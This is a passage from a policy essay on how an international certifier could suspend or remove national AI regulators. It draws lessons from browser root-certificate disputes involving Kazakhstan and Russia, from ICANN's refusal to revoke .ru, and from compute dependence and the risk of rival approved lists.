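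Unless the case is urgent, the regulator should have a chance to reply before it loses any authority. If a dangerous run is under way, the certifier should suspend the regulator first and hold the hearing soon afterwards, perhaps within 14 days. The people who investigated the regulator should not decide the case. Part of the hearing may have to be private to protect technical secrets, but the certifier should always publish its decision and main reasons so that other governments can tell a safety decision from a political one.

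The regulator also needs a right of appeal to a body independent of the certifier. A country could disable that body by blocking appointments, as the United States did at the WTO, where the Appellate Body had too few members to hear new cases from December 2019. A country that lost a dispute could then leave it unresolved by appealing. An AI treaty could reduce this risk by letting judges stay in office until their successors arrive. An appeal should not lift a suspension automatically, because the laboratory could finish its training before the judges ruled.

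The conditions for a removed regulator's return should be fixed when it is removed. Google's root programme, by contrast, sometimes imposes new requirements on applicants before extending them to existing authorities. If the policy changes while an application awaits verification, the applicant must check that it meets the new version and resubmit. This encourages better security, but a government would suspect the certifier of changing the requirements to keep its regulator out. A removed AI regulator should have to meet the standards that apply to every other regulator and make the corrections listed in its removal decision.

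### When the state refuses to accept the decision

A government can reject the whole procedure and tell its companies to keep using its licences. Three cases from the internet suggest when this might work.

Kazakhstan asked Mozilla in 2015 to include a government root certificate in its browser. Mozilla refused after learning that the government intended to use it to intercept traffic. In July 2019 Kazakh internet providers began telling customers in the capital to install a government certificate by hand, and the authorities used it to intercept traffic to sites including Google and Facebook. In early August the government announced the end of what it called a test. Two weeks later Apple, Google and Mozilla blocked the certificate, even on devices whose owners had installed it.

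The browser makers acted after the interception had already stopped, but they made that certificate useless for another attempt. When Kazakhstan tried again with a new certificate in December 2020, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla blocked it within about two weeks. The government had power over its internet providers but depended on foreign browsers and had no popular domestic alternative.

Russia was better prepared. After its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, sanctions led some foreign certificate authorities to stop serving Russian banks and other organisations. In March the digital ministry set up a national certificate authority. The main foreign browsers did not accept its certificates, but two Russian browsers, Yandex Browser and Atom, did. Sberbank, the country's largest bank, moved its websites to the new certificates later that year. To reach them, customers could use a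 Russian browser or install the state's root certificate themselves.

This gave Russia a working alternative at home, though not a very attractive one. Many Russian websites kept their foreign certificates, and most visitors abroad would see warnings on a website that relied on a Russian one. The state's certificate was most useful for services that people could not easily do without, such as online banking.

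In the third case, the organisation with the technical power declined to use it. On 28 February 2022 Ukraine asked ICANN to revoke Russia's main internet domains, including .ru, and to shut down the domain name system's root servers in Russia. ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, refused on 2 March, saying that ICANN had to remain neutral, that its mission did not include punishing countries, and that its agreed policies did not allow it to disconnect a country's domains on its own.

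ICANN was right to refuse Ukraine's request to cut off .ru. Cutting off the domain would have harmed ordinary Russians and encouraged other governments to build separate systems. More importantly, Ukraine wanted to punish an invasion and had not accused the managers of .ru of breaking the rules for running a domain. An AI certifier should likewise remove regulators only for improper licensing. If it also removed them to punish wars or human rights abuses, every government with a powerful rival would have a reason to prepare its own list of approved regulators.

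ICANN's refusal also shows that an organisation that controls a root key may not use it against a state. An organisation that depends on worldwide acceptance may value its neutrality more than any single enforcement action. An AI certifier should therefore have a duty, as well as the power, to act when it finds a serious breach.

### Where removal would hurt

For AI, the most important question is where a country gets its computing power. Suppose a laboratory plans a 100-day training run using 10,000 chips, of which 8,000 are in foreign data centres. If its national regulator is removed and those data centres reject its licence, the run would take about 500 days on the remaining 2,000 chips. If only 2,000 of the chips were abroad, it would take 125 days. Removal would therefore do much more damage to a project that relies mainly on foreign chips. These figures assume that the laboratory can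 divide the work perfectly and cannot replace the lost chips.

Removal works fastest against a country that rents its computing power abroad, because the cloud provider can stop a training run immediately. A country that has imported its chips can continue for some time, unless the chips contain licences that expire. Removal would be weakest against a country that makes its own chips and runs its own data centres.

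The United States and China come closest to that position, though neither is fully independent. American companies design the leading AI chips, but the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of them, using machines from the Dutch company ASML. Taiwan and the Netherlands could in theory do the American industry great damage, but they are very unlikely to do so over an improper licence because both rely heavily on the United States for their security. China makes AI chips too, but export controls keep it from buying the most advanced manufacturing equipment. Because those controls already exist, a certifier that removed China's regulator could threaten China with little more.

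Removing either great power's regulator would still have some effect. Foreign data centres could refuse to serve that country's laboratories, and other governments could keep out models trained under the regulator's licences. A published finding that the regulator had broken the rules might also influence investors, insurers or the country's own courts. But a government that believed it was close to a decisive lead in AI would probably accept these consequences. The agreement would then depend on what else the other great power could offer or threaten.

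This makes the system unfair, because it would be strict with countries such as Kazakhstan and lenient with the two that matter most. That limits what removal can be expected to achieve, but the power is still worth keeping. Without it, a laboratory could escape its own regulator by moving to any small country with a friendly government and a large data centre.

### The danger of rival lists

A powerful state that rejected its regulator's removal could publish its own list and invite allies to join. The Internet Governance Project expected that if the EU could dictate what browsers trust, India, China or the United States might claim the same right. Browser makers would then have to ignore national laws, defer to governments or maintain different lists for different countries. The industry statement also warned that some websites might become inaccessible outside Europe.

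So far, the EU's list has not split the web in this way. Chrome and Firefox can carry it beside their own lists because it is used only to confirm who owns a website. Two lists of AI regulators would conflict directly, because both would determine who may train a dangerous model.

Suppose the United States and China each lead a group of countries with its own list of approved regulators, and a cloud provider in Brazil has customers from both groups. If the provider accepts licences from regulators on either list, laboratories can use whichever list has the weaker rules. If it requires approval from both, each group can block the other's laboratories. If it chooses one, it loses customers, and Brazil may have to choose a side too. Each group would also be tempted to relax its rules to attract more members.

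The risk of a split should make a certifier more careful with large countries, but it should not give them immunity. If the certifier ignored open cheating by a great power, the single list would survive, but other countries would stop trusting it. Suspending the regulator's authority over only the largest training runs would be a sensible first step, because most of its licences would remain valid and its government would still have a reason to stay.

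The treaty could also prepare for a split by setting a few minimum rules that would still apply if members formed separate lists. Both groups might agree to require independent evaluations before the largest training runs, log a hash of every licence, and report stolen keys to each other. Both would benefit from the last rule, because a thief with either group's signing key could license a run that neither group knew about.
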